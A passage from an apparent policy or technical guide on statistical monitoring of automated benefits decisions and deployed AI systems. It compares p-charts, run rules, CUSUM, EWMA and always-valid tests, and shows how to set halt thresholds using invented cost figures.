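*The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) describes a newer chart that uses a single formula for proportions, rates and averages. For proportions and rates, its limits match Laney's. The paper illustrates the effect of a varying denominator with data from a Danish diabetes clinic for children. Average blood glucose appeared to jump in April 2020, the first month of lockdown, when few children came. Once the limits allowed for the small number of children, the month no longer stood out.

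### What wider limits can hide

Widening the limits tenfold can look like a convenient way to stop a chart from signalling, and it delays the detection of real faults. Suppose the agency with 400,000 decisions a week finds that its *σ_z* is 10. Its limits return to 3.97 and 6.03 per cent, the same as those of an agency a hundredth of its size. If a fault then wrongly sanctions an extra 2,000 people a week and raises the rate to 5.5 per cent, the corrected chart takes 16 or 17 weeks on average to signal. By then the system has wrongly sanctioned about 33,000 people.

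The uncorrected chart would do no better, though it would signal more often. With that much natural variation, it signals in about 76 per cent of weeks when nothing is wrong and in about 92 per cent of weeks during the fault, a difference nobody reading it would notice. Narrow limits don't help because the overall rate doesn't contain the information needed to find the fault quickly.

A better objection, from Mohammed and colleagues, is that statistical allowances for overdispersion are a "technical fix" that does not explain why the extra variation exists. They say that finding out takes detective work. They knew that emergency admissions differ by day of the week, so in one of their charts they plotted only Mondays. An agency that runs its renewals every second week could likewise chart the renewal weeks separately. Separating out each known cause reduces *σ_z* and narrows the limits, which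 restores some of the sensitivity that the agency's volume ought to provide.

Finding the cause of the extra variation matters most when that variation is itself the fault. If a data match wrongly flags people every other week, nearly every moving range in the baseline includes the effect, and Laney's limits widen enough that the affected weeks fall inside them. A fault that begins halfway through the baseline and persists is less of a problem because it inflates only the moving range for the week it began.

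Hospital teams do not always distinguish real changes from harmless variation. *Closing the Fluid Gap* describes an intravenous fluids project at three hospital sites, where the team found overdispersion and switched to a p′-chart. The project had only 825 orders from before its changes began, so the problem isn't confined to very large volumes. But at one site, use of the recommended fluid had already risen from about 20 to 44 per cent after a new guideline. A real change like that one can produce a high result on an overdispersion test, just as harmless variation can. An agency should therefore check the plotted points and its record of software changes before applying the correction.

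### Large jumps and small rises

A p-chart works best for detecting a large, sudden jump, such as one caused by a faulty software release. If an agency makes 1,000 decisions a week and normally refuses 10 per cent of them, the chart's limits are 7.15 and 12.85 per cent. If a release doubles the refusal rate to 20 per cent, the first weekly point is practically certain to fall outside those limits. If the agency plots daily figures instead, at 200 decisions a day, the upper limit is 16.4 per cent and the chart has about a nine in ten chance of signalling on the first day.

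The chart takes about 32 weeks on average to signal a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. After the rise, the weekly rate varies around 11 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points. The upper limit is 1.85 points above 11 per cent, or 1.87 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 3.1 per cent of values lie beyond that, so the average wait is 1/0.031 weeks. Benneyan gives the exact binomial sum for the chance that a point stays inside the limits, which brings the wait nearer to 30 weeks. In 32 weeks the agency refuses about 320 extra people. About one such chart in five would still not have signalled after a year.

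Plotting less often helps with the small rise. If the agency pools four weeks into each point, the average wait falls from 32 weeks to about 20, and false alarms become four times rarer. But a disastrous release may then run for most of a month before anyone plots the next point. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in much smaller hospital samples. For a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, increasing the number of patients per point from 30 to 500 lengthened the average interval between false alarms from 2,190 patients to 94,500, while the number of patients treated before a true signal went only from 270 to 1,000. Plotting an automated system's data twice takes almost no extra effort, so an agency can run a daily chart for disasters and a monthly one for smaller changes.

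### Run rules

The control limits apply to one point at a time, so they miss patterns that most people would easily see. For example, after a rise to 11 per cent, about 84 per cent of the weekly points lie above the old centre line. Supplementary "run rules" treat such patterns as signals. According to Mohammed and colleagues, three are widely used: eight points in a row on one side of the centre line, two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations from the centre line on the same side, and eight points in a row all rising or all falling.

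People disagree about how long a run must be to count as a signal. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart*, guidance from a government health body in New South Wales, uses seven points on one side. Lloyd Nelson, whose 1984 rules are built into much statistical software, chose nine. According to SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure*, he wanted false signals to be about as likely as under the three-sigma rule. If the process is steady and each point is equally likely to fall on either side, the average wait for a run of *k* points on the same side is 2^*k* − 1 points, which is 127 for seven, 255 for eight and 511 for nine.

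The next table shows the average number of weeks to a signal when each of these rules is added to the three-sigma limits at the agency with 1,000 decisions a week. The averages hold if weekly values are independent and roughly normal.

| Refusal rate | Limits only | With seven in a row | With eight in a row | With nine in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 370 | 96 | 153 | 217 |
| 11% | 32 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
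| 12% | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 15% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the small rise, a rule of eight cuts the wait from 32 weeks to 13 and the number of extra refusals from about 320 to 130, but it gives a false alarm every three years instead of every seven. A rule of nine looks better for most agencies, since it takes two weeks longer than a rule of eight and gives a false alarm only every four years. The rules don't help with a large jump, which the limits catch anyway.

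Independence matters more for runs than for the limits. When a backlog takes a month to clear, one high week tends to follow another, and runs appear even though nothing is wrong. Laney's correction doesn't prevent this, because it changes the width of the limits but not which side of the centre line the points fall on. An agency whose rates drift this way can expect more false runs than the table gives.

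Trend rules detect too little to justify their false alarms. The Clinical Excellence Commission also counts five points in a row rising or falling as a signal, but on a steady process that happens by chance roughly once every 75 weeks. In simulations, *Run Charts Revisited* (Anhøj and Olesen, 2014) found the trend rule "virtually useless" for detecting a steady drift, which is its only purpose. Random variation from week to week is usually larger than the drift, and a single small move in the opposite direction breaks the sequence. Using more rules doesn't solve the problem. *Diagnostic Value of Run Chart Analysis* (Anhøj, 2015) compared several published sets of rules on simulated data and judged one popular set to be of questionable value because it gave so many false positives.

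Neuburger and colleagues used hospital data to show that a run rule can signal when three-sigma limits do not. They charted deaths within 90 days of bowel cancer surgery at a hospital with about 30 such operations a month and a baseline death rate of 3 per cent. No monthly point crossed the three-sigma limits in 16 months. The run rule signalled in month 13, at the eighth consecutive point above the baseline. A CUSUM, which adds up small departures as they occur, had already signalled in month 9.

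## Cumulative sum charts for small lasting changes

A rule that counts points in a row on one side of the centre line helps a control chart detect small rises, but it ignores how far the points are from the line. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician Ewan Page published a method that takes this distance into account, now called the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The analyst keeps a running total of departures from the baseline and investigates when the total grows too large.

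### Scoring each decision

For yes-or-no decisions, the analyst chooses two rates: the baseline *p*₀ and a "bad" rate *p*₁ that the agency would want to detect quickly. Each decision then receives a score *w*, the logarithm of how much more probable that decision is under the bad rate than under the baseline:

- for a refusal, *w* = ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)
- for a grant, *w* = ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

The running total after decision *t* is

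*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *wₜ*),

starting from zero, and the chart signals when *S* passes a threshold *h*.

If the baseline is 10 per cent and the bad rate 11 per cent, each refusal adds ln(0.11/0.10), or 0.095, to the total, and each grant adds ln(0.89/0.90), or −0.011. About 8.5 grants therefore offset one refusal. The total tends to fall back to zero at the baseline, where there are nine grants for every refusal, and to climb at 11 per cent, where there are about 8.1.

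These invented figures show nine weeks after such a rise at an agency that makes 1,000 decisions a week, with the total worked out at the end of each week:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals per 1,000 | 112 | 107 | 118 | 97 | 116 | 112 | 120 | 109 | 118 |
| Running total | 0.75 | 0.97 | 2.37 | 1.52 | 2.70 | 3.45 | 5.06 | 5.49 | 6.88 |

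With a threshold of 6, the CUSUM signals in week nine. A p-chart would signal only at 129 refusals in one week, and no week reaches that number. The low count in week four would reset a rule that signals after eight consecutive points above the centre line, but it lowers the CUSUM by less than one unit.

Logarithms are hard to explain to a minister, but *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, by Mousavi and Reynolds, gives an equivalent form that is easier to describe. At this agency, the analyst keeps a running total of refusals in excess of 10.5 per cent of cases, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and investigates when it reaches about 56.

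Without the floor at zero, a good year would push the total far below zero, and a new fault would have to cancel all of that before anyone noticed it. *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality*, by Woodall, Fogel and Steiner, describes this problem in hospital charts, where people speak of a surgeon building up "credit".

### Nine weeks instead of 32

At 1,000 decisions a week, the scores push the total down by an average of 0.525 a week at the baseline and up by 0.540 a week after the rise. Approximations based on Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests then give the average run lengths in weeks:

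- with no change, (*e^h* − *h* − 1)/0.525
- after a rise to 11 per cent, (*h* − 1 + *e*^−*h*)/0.540.

For a fair comparison, the CUSUM should give false alarms as rarely as the p-chart does. A p-chart with three-sigma limits gives one about every 370 weeks, but half of these signal a fall, so it falsely signals a rise about every 741 weeks. Setting *h* to 5.98 gives the CUSUM the same false alarm rate. It then takes 9.2 weeks on average to detect the fault, against 32 for the p-chart. The fault causes ten extra refusals a week, so the agency wrongly refuses about 92 people before the signal instead of about 320.

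The average delay is 9.2 weeks if the running total is at zero when the fault begins, which is the worst case. The total is usually a little higher, which brings the average down to about eight weeks. The formulas assume that the analyst updates the total after every decision. With weekly updates, the total can overshoot the threshold by a wide margin, so *h* should be about 4.8 to give the same false-alarm rate. The delay remains about nine weeks.

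This CUSUM detects only rises. An agency that also wants to detect falls can run a second one with a bad rate below the baseline. According to Woodall and colleagues, the false-alarm rates of the two charts roughly add, so two charts that each give a false alarm every 741 weeks on average would together give one about every 370 weeks.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that, in general, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with *h*, while the detection delay grows only linearly. At this agency, making false alarms ten times rarer would add 4.3 weeks to the delay, or about 43 more wrongful refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms and late detection each cause.

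### Choosing the bad rate

A CUSUM works best for the change it was designed to detect. The next table shows the average detection delay in weeks for three choices of bad rate, each with a threshold that gives one false alarm about every 741 weeks.

| Chart | Threshold | Rise to 11% | Rise to 12% | Rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with bad rate 11% | 6.0 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM with bad rate 12% | 7.3 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
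| CUSUM with bad rate 15% | 9.0 | 42 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| p-chart | Not applicable | 32 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Mousavi and Reynolds believe that the precise choice of bad rate isn't critical, and the first two rows support this. But the third row shows that an analyst who sets the bad rate at 15 per cent, perhaps because only very large rises seem worth detecting, gets a chart that is slower than a p-chart to detect a rise to 11 per cent. A sensible bad rate is the smallest rise that the agency would want to investigate. The daily p-chart already detects very large jumps quickly, so there is little reason to design the CUSUM for them too.

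A CUSUM can also help with changes smaller than the one it was designed for. If refusals rise by only half a percentage point, to 10.5 per cent, the chart in the first row takes about 34 weeks to signal, compared with about 129 weeks for the p-chart.

### Uneven waits and unsafe assumptions

Run lengths vary widely around their average, so *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data* (Crowder, 2023), a Sandia National Laboratories report, uses medians instead. Crowder designed a CUSUM for an expensive electronic part made for the US nuclear security complex, with a normal failure rate of 0.5 per cent. The chart signals if four parts fail within a stretch of about 95. When the failure rate doubles to 1 per cent, the median wait for a signal is 881 parts, but one run in twenty signals within 172 parts and one in twenty takes more than 3,500. On past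 production data, the chart flagged four failures among 61 parts, although the problem had not persisted and the overall failure rate was only 0.2 per cent. The plant then adopted the chart for continuing production.

An error in the baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. A baseline estimated from 25 weeks of data, or 25,000 decisions, has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. If the true rate is 10.2 per cent and the analyst has estimated it at 10, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 160 weeks instead of every 741. A p-chart is less sensitive to a small baseline error because it doesn't accumulate the error from week to week. The agency should therefore use a longer baseline for a CUSUM than for a p-chart, if the process was stable for long enough to provide one.

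The formulas also assume that decisions are independent. Mousavi and Reynolds tested what happens when each outcome is slightly correlated with the one before it. With a baseline rate of 1 per cent and a bad rate of 2.5 per cent, their CUSUM gave a false alarm every 29,249 observations with no correlation. A correlation of 0.10 reduced that to 12,661, and the p-chart deteriorated as much. Benefits software often processes similar cases together, such as all the renewals from one employer's payroll file, so correlations of this size are plausible. Mousavi and Reynolds derive a different score that allows for the correlation. A simpler remedy is to estimate the false-alarm rate by running the chart on old data in the order in which the software made the decisions, then raise *h* until the rate is acceptable.

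### Scoring each case against its own risk

So far every claimant has had the same expected chance of refusal. A risk-adjusted CUSUM, which Stefan Steiner and others introduced for surgery in 2000, removes that assumption. A statistical model, usually a logistic regression, predicts each patient's own probability *p*₀ of dying. The analyst then chooses a change in the odds of death, such as a doubling, and works out the bad rate for that patient. For a change by a factor *R*, it is

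*p*₁ = *Rp*₀/(1 + *p*₀(*R* − 1)).

The scores and the running total then work as before. Applied to benefits, with *R* = 2, they would look like this:

| Predicted chance of refusal | Bad rate | Score if refused | Score if granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | +0.64 | −0.05 |
| 40% | 57.1% | +0.36 | −0.34 |

A refusal counts more when the claim was simple than when it was doubtful from the start. If more self-employed people apply one spring, the total number of refusals rises, but the model's prediction rises too, so the chart stays flat.

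Woodall and colleagues warn that the threshold *h* depends heavily on the mix of predicted risks, so a value that suits one hospital's patients may give far too many false alarms at another. To deal with this, newer methods use simulation to recalculate the limit for each patient in turn. Woodall and colleagues also give the more basic warning that a risk-adjusted chart detects only departures from the model's predictions, so the model has to be accurate.

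The second warning is serious for a benefits agency, because a model trained on faulty decisions will predict the same faults, and the chart will count them as expected. Suppose that among 1,000 weekly claims the software refuses 40 of 100 self-employed people, when only 15 should be refused under the law. A model trained on those decisions will give self-employed claimants a 40 per cent chance of refusal, so the chart will count all 25 wrongful refusals each week as expected. Now suppose that the number of self-employed claimants doubles and other claims fall to match. Wrongful refusals double to 50 a week, and total refusals rise from 100 to about 133. The unadjusted CUSUM would signal in about two weeks, but the risk-adjusted chart would stay flat because the model predicts the increase.

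Surgical monitoring is partly protected against this. Whether a patient died doesn't depend on the model, and analysts usually fit the model to data from many hospitals, so one bad hospital has little influence on it. With automated decisions, the outcome on the chart is the software's own decision, and there may be only one system in the country to supply data for the model.

The best training data would be a random sample of files that reviewers have reopened and corrected, but such samples are usually small and would support only a crude model. Decisions made before the software was introduced could also be used if the law hasn't changed much. With either source, the analyst should leave out predictors that the software itself creates, such as a flag for a missing record, because a fault may act through them. An unadjusted chart is also worth running beside the adjusted one. If only the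 unadjusted chart signals, someone should check the files of the group that has grown before attributing the rise to a change in applicants.

Risk-adjusted scores are even harder to read than ordinary ones. Woodall and colleagues recommend showing a simpler chart of observed minus expected deaths, while the CUSUM runs in the background and supplies the signals. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, also look for a statistically sound chart that surgeons can understand without help. An agency could similarly plot "refusals above the number expected", a quantity that a manager can discuss.

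### Moving averages

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart is the main alternative to a CUSUM. Each week the analyst calculates a new average, *zₜ* = λ*xₜ* + (1 − λ)*zₜ*₋₁, where *xₜ* is that week's rate and λ is a weight, often between 0.05 and 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the latest week counts for a tenth of the average, and a week's influence halves about every six and a half weeks. Averaging removes much of the chance variation, so the limits can be narrower. For the agency with a 10 per cent refusal rate, limits at 2.7 standard deviations of the average are about 9.4 and 10.6 per cent, compared with 7.15 and 12.85 on the p-chart, with about the same false-alarm rate. The EWMA detects a rise to 11 per cent roughly as quickly as the CUSUM and is easier to explain, because its line is an estimate of the current refusal rate.

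*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods for a group of 44 urology practices in Michigan. The group had issued guidelines on which men with newly diagnosed prostate cancer needed a bone scan, and the share of unnecessary scans had fallen from 11.4 to 5.9 per cent. It wanted to know how soon a chart would reveal that the rate had risen again. The study simulated a typical practice with 26 relevant patients a quarter and set every chart to give a false signal in 10 per cent of five-year periods. It then returned the rate to 11.4 per cent in 10,000 simulated runs.

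| Chart | Average quarters to signal |
|---|---|
| p-chart | 23.0 |
| CUSUM on quarterly totals | 7.2 |
| CUSUM patient by patient | 6.7 |
| EWMA | 5.5 |

The p-chart took nearly six years to signal. On one practice's real data, the CUSUM on quarterly totals gave a signal but the p-chart did not. The researchers ranked the p-chart easiest to read, followed by the EWMA, but they relied on their own judgement and did not test this on physicians. The group decided to adopt the EWMA.

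The gap between the p-chart and the other methods is large enough to trust. The EWMA's lead over the CUSUM is less certain to hold elsewhere, because it depends on how each chart is tuned, and Inadomi and colleagues note that earlier studies found only a modest difference between the two. A practice with 26 patients a quarter expects one or two unnecessary scans, which gives a p-chart very little data. In an automated system that makes thousands of decisions a week, the other methods would have a smaller advantage over the p-chart for large faults but would keep their advantage for small ones.

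### Tests that allow continuous checking

An agency may want a stronger guarantee than a long average run length, such as at most a 5 per cent chance of ever halting a sound system by mistake. Ordinary confidence intervals can't provide this under repeated checking because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, they are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

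Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms in a common way of evaluating AI products, in which one language model (the "judge") scores another system's output. Many teams compare recent scores with a reference using a test at the 5 per cent significance level, and repeat the test with every new observation. On streams in which nothing had changed, this procedure gave a false alarm 75 per cent of the time.

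Always-valid tests solve the problem with a betting argument. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the refusal rate has risen from 10 to 11 per cent. Each refusal multiplies the gambler's money by 0.11/0.10, or 1.1, and each grant multiplies it by 0.89/0.90, or about 0.989. If the true rate is still 10 per cent, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.10 × (0.11/0.10) + 0.90 × (0.89/0.90) = 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), a gambler who makes fair bets without borrowing has at most a one in twenty chance of turning £1 into £20, however long the betting goes on. Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the general rule of multiplying the e-values together and raising an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever giving a false alarm.

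The CUSUM's scores are the logarithms of the multipliers, so the logarithm of the gambler's fortune is a CUSUM without the floor at zero. A fortune of £20 corresponds to a running total of 3.0, which the chart reaches in about 5.5 weeks if a fault is present from the first day. But the gambler loses money steadily while the system is sound. After a normal year the running total falls to about −27, and a fault that begins then takes about 56 weeks to detect. A lifetime guarantee is therefore most useful over a short, fixed period, such as the first months after a new release.

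One remedy is to start a new gambler every week or month and watch all of them together. This restores the speed, but the guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms, as it does for a CUSUM, instead of the chance of ever having one. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses both designs to monitor models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. The version with a fixed start has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever giving a false alarm. The restarted version guarantees only an average of at least 20 months between false alarms, but in simulations of a stable model over 144 months it gave a false alarm in only 6 to 7 per cent of runs.

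Xu's method also separates a change in how many people are affected from a change in who they are. When mortgage rates fall, early repayments rise everywhere, and a model's predictions can be too low even though it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu takes the number of repayments each month as given and tests only whether they came from the borrowers the model rated most likely to repay early. A model left without updates from January 2016 showed a change in level by January 2018 and a weaker link between scores and repayment in April. A benefits agency could apply the same test after a recession. A rise in refusals among groups with high predicted refusal rates may be due to the economy, while a rise among people with simple claims is more likely to be due to a fault.

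Always-valid tests protect only against repeated checking. If the true baseline is 10.2 per cent rather than the assumed value, the bet is no longer fair, and the 5 per cent limit on the chance of a false alarm does not hold.

### Proposals for deployed AI

Most published proposals to use these methods on working AI systems come from medicine. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They argue that monitoring should use tests with stated error rates instead of occasional manual checks. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews early examples, including a CUSUM chart used to monitor an AI system that analysed audio recordings for COVID-19,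 and control charts applied to radiology data.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) extends the risk-adjusted CUSUM to any model that outputs probabilities. The chart signals when events stop occurring as often as the model predicts, and it needs only the predictions and the outcomes. That would suit an agency that buys a fraud-scoring model from a supplier who won't reveal how it works. But outcomes are harder to get for an agency than for a hospital, which learns whether every surgical patient survived. The agency usually learns whether a claimant committed fraud only if it investigates, and it mostly investigates people with high scores, so it would have to investigate a random sample of the others as well.

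The same paper explains that the Page–Hinkley test, which machine-learning engineers often use to detect change, is mathematically a CUSUM. Engineers tend to set its baseline to the average of all observations so far, including the current one, so a slow fault shifts the baseline too. In Li's experiments, a carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley test kept false alarms within the allowed limit but detected a real, subtle change in the judge only 8 per cent of the time. Li's own always-valid test detected a silent change of the judge's version in all 60 runs at the main settings. The difference may be due as much to tuning as to the type of test, since a CUSUM detects changes quickly only when they are near the size it was tuned for.

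Li's most useful idea for public agencies is a way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. The judge repeatedly scores a fixed set of old cases, mixed in with the new ones. People labelled these cases before monitoring began, so a change in the product can't affect them, and any shift in their scores must come from the judge. If an agency's reviewers begin to overturn more decisions, either the software has got worse or the reviewers have become stricter. To tell which, the agency could give its reviewers the same closed files from time to time, though they may recognise files they have seen before.

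*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes running risk-adjusted CUSUMs and sequential tests on how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge in random audits. When the total crosses the threshold, the hospital would review the clinical system, the judge, its marking criteria and the mix of cases, since any of the four could have caused the change. The paper also warns against simply switching off a judge that has been blocking unsafe outputs, because patients may lose a safeguard. The hospital should check before release that its fallback works. A benefits agency has the same reason to test its manual process before a chart first signals.

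## Setting the level that halts a system

An agency with a tested manual fallback still has to decide how far a charted measure may move before someone switches the software off. It can adopt a conventional limit, choose how many false alarms it will tolerate, or estimate the losses from false and late halts and look for the level that minimizes their total. The level it chooses determines how many people a fault harms before the halt and how often the agency stops a sound system.

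### Conventions and tolerated false alarms

The best-known convention is the three-sigma limit. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), Shewhart recommended it because, in a wide range of industrial processes, it roughly balanced the cost of searching for faults that didn't exist against the cost of missing real ones. A manufacturer pays both costs, but a benefits agency pays for unnecessary halts while claimants bear most of the harm from the faults it misses. The balance Shewhart found in factories may therefore be wrong for claimants.

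England's maternity services set alarm thresholds according to the false-alarm rate they will tolerate. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced the national introduction of the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS), which runs a CUSUM on stillbirths and newborn deaths after full-term pregnancies. NHS England's *Annex 4* explains that the chart is designed to detect a doubling of deaths compared with the national rate, so in each period it adds the number of deaths and subtracts about 1.44 times the number expected. When the death rate has not changed, the average run length is 20 points for the amber threshold and 100 for the red.

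NHS England describes these thresholds as giving 95 and 99 per cent confidence that an increase is real. An average run length can't give that confidence, because the share of signals that are real also depends on how often real increases happen. If a real doubling begins once in every 200 points, a site will have about ten false amber signals and two false red ones for each real doubling. That many false signals may be acceptable for MOSS, where a signal leads to a safety check, but would be far too many if each one closed a labour ward. The tolerable false-alarm rate therefore depends on what the agency does after a signal.

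### Least expected cost

Acheson Duncan proposed in 1956 that manufacturers should choose the chart settings with the lowest long-run cost. In 1986 Lorenzen and Vance published a general formula for doing so, which *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) sets out term by term. The formula divides time into cycles, each of which starts with a sound process and ends when a fault has been repaired. The analyst adds up the expected costs of a cycle, including false alarms, bad output, repairs and sampling, and divides the total by the cycle's expected length.

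An agency can simplify this. Its software already records every decision, so sampling costs almost nothing, and the cost of a repair is about the same at any threshold. If faults are rare, the part of the weekly cost that depends on the threshold is approximately

λ*D* × *ARL*₁ + *F*/*ARL*₀,

where λ is the chance that a fault begins in a given week, *D* is the harm it does each week, and *F* is the cost of a false halt. *ARL*₁ is the average number of weeks a fault runs before the chart signals, and *ARL*₀ is the average number of weeks between false halts.

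Take the CUSUM for a stream of 1,000 decisions a week, designed to detect a rise in refusals from 10 to 11 per cent. Suppose that a fault causes 10 wrongful refusals a week, each doing £2,000 of harm, that one fault begins every 100 weeks, and that a false halt costs £100,000. All of these inputs are invented. With the run-length formulas given earlier for this chart, the weekly costs are:

| Threshold *h* | Weeks between false halts | Weeks to detect a fault | Harm from faults | Cost of false halts | Total |
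|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 3.8 | £759 | £3,264 | £4,023 |
| 4 | 94 | 5.6 | £1,118 | £1,058 | £2,176 |
| 5 | 271 | 7.4 | £1,484 | £369 | £1,853 |
| 6 | 755 | 9.3 | £1,853 | £132 | £1,985 |
| 7 | 2,074 | 11.1 | £2,223 | £48 | £2,271 |

The cost is lowest at a threshold of about 5.0, with a false halt about every 280 weeks and detection in about 7.5 weeks. The full calculation, which divides by the length of the whole cycle, raises the best threshold only to 5.1. Setting the threshold one unit too high adds about 7 per cent to the cost, and one unit too low adds about 17 per cent.

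The same formula can also give the cost of a false halt that a conventional threshold implies. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate as a three-sigma chart has a threshold of 5.98. With the other inputs unchanged, that threshold would be the cheapest only if a false halt cost about £270,000. An agency that copies the industrial convention is therefore implicitly assuming that cost.

Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi found an error in how Lorenzen and Vance's formula treats charts that accumulate past data. The formula assumes the running total is always zero when a fault begins. In tests on EWMA charts, the formula's cost estimates were wrong by up to about 20 per cent, and using it to choose the chart's weighting raised the true cost by up to 46 per cent. The effect is smaller in the example here. Allowing for a running total already above zero shortens the detection delay by almost a week at any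 of these thresholds, so the costs fall but the best threshold hardly changes. Simulation is still safer for a real system, especially as it can use the agency's own past data.

### Who would dispute the inputs

People would probably argue most about the £2,000 figure for harm. A finance director might count only the cost of paying people late, reasoning that the agency repays whatever it wrongly withheld. A welfare adviser would add rent arrears, expensive loans and illness, and point out that people who never challenge a refusal may never get the money back. An average also hides how much greater the harm is for the few people who lose their homes.

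The software's supplier would probably object that an estimate of one fault every 100 weeks is too high. An auditor could reply that the agency's records include only the faults that someone found. The size of the next fault is also uncertain. Celano (2011), in *On the constrained economic design of control charts*, warns that users often don't know enough to choose one size in advance, and that a wrong choice can produce poor settings and a wrong cost estimate.

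The cost of a false halt depends on what the agency stops. Suppose a halt lasts a week and deciding a case by hand costs £100. If the software stops deciding cases altogether, caseworkers must decide all 1,000, which costs £100,000 and delays people whose claims would have been approved. If the software keeps approving claims and passes only the refusals to caseworkers, they decide about 100 cases, which costs £10,000. The next table shows how this change and two others affect the best threshold.

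| Change to the invented inputs | Best threshold | Weeks between false halts | Weeks to detect a fault | People wrongly refused first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 280 | 7.5 | 75 |
| A false halt costs £10,000 | 3.1 | 33 | 3.9 | 39 |
| Each wrongful refusal does £10,000 of harm | 3.6 | 62 | 4.9 | 49 |
| One fault every 500 weeks | 6.6 | 1,365 | 10.3 | 103 |

Making a halt less disruptive nearly halves the number of people a fault harms, even with the same statistical method. An agency may therefore gain more from designing a narrow halt than from refining its estimate of the harm. Modest disagreements about the inputs also matter less than they seem to, because the best threshold depends roughly on the inputs' logarithms. Doubling the harm, the fault rate or the disruption from a false halt changes the detection delay by a little over a week.

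Celano reports that quality staff seldom use economic designs, partly because the models simplify real processes. Researchers have responded by adding constraints. In *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024) seek both low cost and fast detection, and set a minimum average time between false alarms and a maximum average delay. The agency in the example might require at least a year between false halts and detection within five weeks. Thresholds from about 3.5 to 3.7 meet both conditions, and 3.7 is the cheapest. If a minister asked for two years between false halts with the same five-week limit, no threshold on this chart would work, and the agency would have to accept a longer delay or find a better measure.

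### Counting people instead of pounds

An agency can avoid putting a price on harm by limiting the average number of people affected before a fault is detected. This number is *ARL*₁ multiplied by the number of wrongful refusals a week. For the same chart, a limit of 50 people requires detection in five weeks on average, which means a threshold of about 3.7 and a false halt every 66 weeks. About one fault in ten would still run for more than nine weeks and affect more than 90 people.

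*Predicting the false alarm rate in multi‐institution mortality monitoring* (2011) applied this kind of measure to hospitals. It used simulation to find CUSUM thresholds that gave a chosen false-alarm rate, then expressed the harm of a higher threshold as a difference in the number of deaths. For the benefits agency, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 means about 18 more wrongful refusals per fault, but a false halt every 14 or 15 years instead of every five. A minister can decide whether that trade-off is reasonable without first agreeing how to value a refusal.

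A limit of this kind also makes systems of different sizes easier to compare. Suppose the agency made ten times as many decisions, had a fault of the same relative size, and still allowed a false halt every 66 weeks. The fault would affect about 90 people on average, compared with 50 at the smaller agency. The agency would detect it in under a week because the data arrive ten times faster. Overdispersion reduces this advantage in very large systems.

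### Fixed ceilings

All the levels described so far depend on a baseline, but a new system doesn't have one, and an old system's baseline may come from data recorded during a fault. A fixed ceiling needs no past data. For example, the agency might bar the software from refusing more than 15 per cent of claims in a week or suspending more than 400 payments in a day.

At 1,000 decisions a week with a normal refusal rate of 10 per cent, a 15 per cent ceiling would almost never halt a sound system. It would almost always catch a release that doubled refusals in its first week. It supplements the CUSUM and doesn't replace it, because it would almost never catch a rise to 11 per cent. The ceiling is harder to weaken by accident, since re-estimating the baseline doesn't change it.

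The agency could base the ceiling on how quickly it can correct its mistakes. If its reviewers can reopen 400 suspensions a week, software that suspends 2,000 people overnight can create five weeks of work. A ceiling stated as a count also limits the harm when errors grow in proportion to the caseload. But unlike a percentage ceiling, it needs regular revision as the caseload grows.

### Review, slow down, halt

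An agency can reserve its most expensive response for a less sensitive trigger. In 1935 the British Standards Institution adopted control charts with two pairs of limits. Chance alone would put a point above the outer "action" limit once in 1,000 points and above the inner "warning" limit once in 40. *Economic Design of Control Charts with Different Control Limits for Different Assignable Causes* later extended the cost approach to charts with several limits, each with its own response, because different faults need different repairs.

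A single CUSUM can provide three triggers for the invented agency. The table gives the delays for a running total that starts at zero and an agency that works five days a week.

| Threshold | Action | False signal every | Delay if refusals rise to 11% | Delay if they rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
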